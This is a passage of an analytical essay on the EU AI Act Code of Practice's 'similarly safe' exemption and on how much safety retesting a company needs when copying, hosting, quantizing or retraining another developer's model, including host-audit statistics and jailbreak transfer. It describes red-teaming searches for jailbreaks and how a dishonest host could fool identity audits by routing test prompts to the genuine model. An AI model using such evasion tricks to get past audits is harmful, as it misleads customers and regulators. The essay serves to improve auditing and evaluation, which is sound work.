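In the last case, B trains a new model from scratch using A's published recipe, at a scale large enough for the chapter to apply. B is now clearly a provider. B may be able to rely on the assumption of visibility if A has published its weights, data, code and test results, as the most open developers do, but not if A has kept its weights private, however detailed the recipe is.

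The result of the benchmark test could then depend on chance. Suppose B's model is exactly as capable as A's, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of five benchmarks. B's model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of scoring no higher than A's on every benchmark. The result would depend on how large a margin B and the AI Office accepted as negligible.

The argument is harder to make for refusals because, in experiments on small models, rebuilds from the same recipe failed on noticeably different prompts. B could reply that different failures aren't necessarily more dangerous, and that only increases in risk matter under the Code. That is a fair reading, but it works badly if A made its model acceptable by finding and blocking particular jailbreaks, since B's model may be vulnerable to others.

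B would still have to attack its own model, but if the comparison succeeded, it would not have to use independent evaluators. New attacks by these evaluators would probably be more useful for a rebuilt model than for an exact copy. The AI Office would have to judge the claim with little direct evidence from frontier models.

### Why have the exemption?

The drafters' main reason is proportionality. They wanted developers to put the most effort into the greatest risks and to avoid repeating assessments that were still appropriate. The third draft had a similar provision for "safe originator models". Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work for derived models in its response to that draft, *EU AI Act*.

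The number of models may become another reason for the exemption. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warn in their statement that, on some estimates, hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to address this by changing the threshold or making it easier to contest. If it doesn't, the exemption would at least reduce the work required for many less advanced models and free scarce outside evaluators to assess the most capable ones.

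The use of those evaluators was disputed during the drafting. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the second draft, reports that some industry representatives considered mandatory outside assessment too burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the Act. Organisations concerned with long-term risks still wanted it to be mandatory, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to CSIS. The final Code requires it in principle but exempts similarly safe or safer models.

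One objection to this exemption is that developers judge whether their own models are similar enough to qualify. A developer saves time and money if its model qualifies, and the model then goes without evaluation by the outsiders best placed to find a difference the developer missed. The AI Office provides a real check because it receives the justification and can ask for more evidence, but the drafters wrote that the Office needed many more skilled staff.

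The treatment of older models is also hard to defend on safety grounds alone. The drafters' statement names OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then available. All three were on the market before the cut-off, so they could meet the prior-acceptance condition without completing the Code's assessment. Campos complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 long before its safety report, and that it was unclear whether the company had run the evaluations before the release.

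This problem should shrink with time. A model from mid-2025 cannot serve as the reference for a much more capable one, because the newer model would fail the benchmark test. The developer must also know of no other reason to doubt the older model's safety.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new model in a series is allowed to score up to one point above its reference, and then serves as the reference for the next. After five steps, the latest model could be five points above the original, although no single comparison showed an increase of more than one point. The Code doesn't expressly rule out such a chain. The AI Office could prevent it by insisting on a comparison with the last model that outsiders had evaluated.

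### Has anyone used it?

It is unclear from public information whether any developer has relied on Appendix 2. The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Campos expected gradual enforcement and guessed that developers would have to meet about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the enforcement powers began, describes how the company has strengthened its approach to safety in line with the EU framework. This description doesn't show whether OpenAI used the exemption, because a developer could say the same either way.

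Outsiders may not find out when a developer does use it. The developer gives its justification in the Model Report, which it has to send only to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers need not publish summaries for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. B could therefore buy a model without knowing that its developer had skipped external evaluation, unless B asked.

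The Code has one other exemption based on comparing models. It does not require developers to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. This comparison is simpler because it depends only on capability.

Other countries may borrow from these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter could indicate which practices will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. But an assessment accepted under Appendix 2 would not by itself satisfy the law of a country outside the EU, so a company that sells its model in several places may have to justify the same comparison more than once.

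## How little retesting would be enough?

If company B runs an exact copy of company A's model, a day or so of checks may be enough. If B trains its own model, it needs to search for new attacks and will usually have to repeat most of the full safety assessment. B can choose from six checks, listed here from cheapest to dearest:

1. confirm that the model files are A's, using a cryptographic hash
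2. compare the serving setup with the one A documented
3. compare outputs on a set of reference prompts
4. compare failure rates on a fixed set of harmful prompts
5. search for new attacks
6. repeat the full assessment

Checking files, settings and ordinary outputs can show whether B has the same model as A, but measuring how safely that model behaves requires harmful prompts.

### Files and settings

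B can compute a hash in minutes, but if it doesn't match A's, B can't tell from the mismatch whether the change in the files matters.

Identical model files can still produce very different behaviour. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the project behind the popular serving program vLLM, describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 from its public files. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 test requests, while the copy produced 218.

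The main cause was the prompt template. The serving program silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. Checking the files' hashes would not have revealed the fault, because the files were the ones Moonshot had published, but comparing the exact tokens sent to the model would have.

But B can compare its setup only with what A has documented. After several fixes, the copy of Moonshot's model made about 1,000 valid tool calls and more than 300 invalid ones, while Moonshot's own service made no invalid ones. The service had a component, not released with the weights, that stopped the model from calling tools that weren't on offer. If A had a similar undocumented safeguard against harmful requests, B could match A's documentation perfectly and still have a less safe product.

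### Is the host running the stated model?

B may rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and have no way to inspect the files. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test for this situation. B sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are, position by position:

difference = similarity among trusted answers + similarity among host's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

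In an invented example, two trusted answers to a prompt match at 30% of positions on average, two of the host's answers match at 34%, and a trusted answer matches a host's answer at 27%. The difference is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10, and it would be close to zero for identical models. B then repeats the calculation many times with two groups of trusted answers to see whether chance alone could produce 0.10.

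With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In a separate experiment, the test could detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code just from how it continued Wikipedia passages.

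Newer tests need less from the host. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses one answer per prompt, though B must be able to run its own copy of the reference model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks a host's model by asking it to pick a random number, letter or colour, because different models pick different answers most often. Suppose the real model picks 7 in 800 of 1,000 trials, but the host's model picks it in only 30 of 50. If the models were the same, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 audits.

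The full test combines the results of asking five such questions 50 times each. Miao and colleagues tried it on 16 models, including commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

A dishonest host could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. It could also use a cheaper model for a fraction of its traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the second trick by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the stated model.

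B should be careful about which differences a test ignores. Miao and colleagues found that a change of settings could make an honest host fail, and *API-TAIL* deliberately allows for such changes, including a different default system prompt. That tolerance is sensible for catching fraud, but a different system prompt may weaken the refusals, so B has reason to prefer the more sensitive test and accept some false alarms. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether an audit can detect a 4-bit quantized copy also depends on the model and the questions.

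Substituting a different model can make safety results better or worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model endpoints tested, 11 failed an identity check. Harmfulness scores ranged from somewhat below those of the official service to nearly twice as high.

### A stricter comparison for open weights

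B can make a much more precise comparison if it has the weights and the host shares its sampling seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, B can add the same noise, so only differences in the scores can lead to a different token.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the host's token falls below the one B would have chosen. Suppose B's totals are 9.1 for "cannot", 9.0 for "can't" and 4.0 for "sure". If the host returned "can't", the gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding, but the gap of 5.1 for "sure" would need another explanation.

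More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the host ran the model correctly, and 300 tokens of output were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. B can use the method without the host's help by sending requests at temperature zero, because there is then no noise to reproduce.

A cryptographic proof that the host had done the right calculation would be stronger still, but producing one is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and at that rate proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

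If the tokens match on ordinary prompts, B can be fairly confident about the weights and precision. It still can't tell whether a filter for harmful requests is missing, because ordinary prompts would never trigger one. A few harmful prompts in the reference set would help B check for the filter.

### Developers' own checks of hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the company built its first verifier because customers could not easily see that Kimi K2 performed differently from host to host. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts' tool-calling behaviour was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

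The newer version has six parts, each meant to expose a particular fault. The first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, and the host must pass it before going further. A five-minute image-reading test catches gross errors. Long mathematics problems reveal memory bugs and damage from quantization that short tests can miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and it plans to keep a public leaderboard of their results.

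None of the six parts measures refusals, but B could add a safety test at little extra cost to the workflow's 240 processor-hours.

### How many harmful prompts does B need?

Suppose A's model fails on 2% of harmful prompts, and B wants to show that its own model is no more than one percentage point worse. B is willing to accept a 5% risk of passing a model that is a full point worse. It also wants an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equally safe. The number of independent prompts needed for each model is:

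n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The term 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 reflects the random variation in two failure rates of about 2%, and 0.01 is the margin. Halving the margin to half a point would quadruple the number of prompts to about 9,700.

Each model would fail on about 48 of the 2,400 prompts. To pass, B's model could fail on only about eight more prompts than A's. A full percentage point would be 24 more, but the limit is stricter to allow for chance differences in the results.

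If A's log covers the same prompts, with the same settings and judge, B only has to test its own model. Miao and colleagues list a price of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, 2,400 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $24, plus the cost of judging them.

Finding enough distinct prompts is harder. Larsen combined two standard collections and had 876 prompts left after removing near-duplicates. With that many, B could only rule out increases of about 1.7 points or more. Repeating the same prompts would add much less evidence than testing new ones.

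The 2,400 prompts also support a claim only about the average. Bugaud found that compliance could vary by up to 84.4 percentage points within a single topic. B would need about 17,000 prompts to get the same assurance for each of seven topics.

### Giving both models the same prompts

B can often manage with fewer prompts if it compares the two models prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both models fail, or both refuse, then add nothing to the difference between them. Only prompts on which exactly one model fails matter. If d is the share of such prompts and the models are equally safe overall, the formula becomes:

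n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / 0.01²

| How the failures overlap | d | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 3.9% | about 2,400 |
| Half of each model's failures are shared | 2% | about 1,240 |
| Three-quarters are shared | 1% | about 620 |

In the last row, B would expect the models' results to differ on only about six prompts, so the formula is rough there. The saving is greatest for a close copy, which B has least reason to doubt. A retrained model shares fewer failures with A's model, so B needs more prompts to test it. Either way, B needs A's result for every prompt, which a summary report won't contain.

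### Rare failures

Some failures are serious enough to matter even at a rate of one in 100,000. To rule out a doubling of that rate with the same confidence, B would need about 1.2 million prompts for each model. 300 results with no failures support an upper limit of only about 1% on the failure rate.

At the Claude Opus price, the answers would cost about $12,000, which a large company could afford. But nobody has a million independent harmful prompts that resemble what real users will send. Judging the answers would also be difficult. B would expect about 12 real failures, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would add about 1,200 false alarms. People could read the flagged answers, but they wouldn't find the failures the judge missed.

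For these risks, B has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the model has the dangerous knowledge, whether a filter would catch the answer, and whether skilled attackers can force a failure.

### Why known attacks flatter a retrained model

Suppose A gives B 100 jailbreaks that each break A's model at least nine times in ten. If the two models were like the small ones that Chang and colleagues trained from the same recipe, only about 61 of the jailbreaks would break B's model as reliably, so B's model would look much safer than A's.

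This would be mostly a selection effect, because A chose the jailbreaks that worked on A's model. If B collected 100 that worked on its own model, A's model would look safer than B's on those.

B's training data could make the problem worse. Public safety datasets contain known jailbreaks, and Chang and colleagues had to remove test prompts that also appeared in their post-training data. If B doesn't do the same, its model may learn to refuse the exact test prompts but not new versions of the same attacks.

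A fresh search avoids both problems if B puts real effort into it. If B has access to A's model, it should attack both models with the same tools for the same length of time, because the number of jailbreaks found depends on how hard people look. A's list is a better starting point if both models come from the same pretraining run. The best attack template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of such pairs, compared with 27% of pairs from separate runs.

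### Matching the checks to the transfer

The experiments suggest a reasonable minimum amount of retesting for each kind of transfer. Most of the evidence on refusals comes from small models, so applying it to frontier models is a judgement call.

| What B does | Reasonable minimum | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Runs A's weights | Hash, settings, and reference prompts that include some harmful ones | The outputs differ without explanation, or A's filters are missing |
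| Quantizes or fine-tunes the weights | A fixed safety set covering B's own topics and languages; after fine-tuning, also a search for new attacks | The model has gained new abilities, or its failure rate exceeds the margin |
| Retrains from A's recipe | A fixed safety set, a search for new attacks, and tests of dangerous abilities | The safety case depends on A having blocked particular attacks |
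| Trains another model to A's specification | The full assessment | Not applicable |

B should repeat the tests whenever it quantizes or fine-tunes the weights again, since a different rounding method or training seed can change what the model refuses. The pattern of failures can also help check a copy's origin, because 50 jailbreak prompts were usually enough to identify which pretraining run a small model came from.

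A company that retrains often may want to make a claim about its training recipe rather than one model, in which case it should test several runs. In Chang and colleagues' study, using three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the typical error in the estimate of a recipe's average failure rate from 3.4 percentage points to 2.0.

### Is light testing worth the risk?

Light checks are least informative about the failures that would do the most harm. A hash can't reveal a jailbreak that A never found, and a fixed safety set is too small to detect a one-in-100,000 failure. Attackers will also look for whatever the checks left out. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse could reasonably conclude that a light check gives B false confidence, and that B should do a full assessment or not release the model.

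Retesting every variant fully is difficult in practice because there are so many. Gao and colleagues audited 31 Llama services. Giving each one the 20 working days that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations would have taken 620 working days, and many of the services would have changed by then. Because services change, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) includes the time of measurement in its definition of a hosted model.

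Even a developer's own service can develop faults after testing. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A full assessment done before the bug appeared would not have caught it, but a small daily comparison of outputs might have.

Some evidence also suggests that related models behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama models from several generations produced unsafe text less than 0.12% of the time on one benchmark about demographic groups, and suggests that one model can reasonably represent its family. This supports lighter testing for ordinary risks, but the results are average rates on a narrow test and don't show which attacks work.

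A sensible compromise is to assess each set of weights thoroughly once, then use quick checks to confirm that each host is running those weights with the right settings. The 31 services offered only four models, so four full assessments would have taken 80 working days. The 11 services that failed the identity test would have needed closer attention, but even a full assessment of each would have brought the total to 300 working days, less than half of the original 620.
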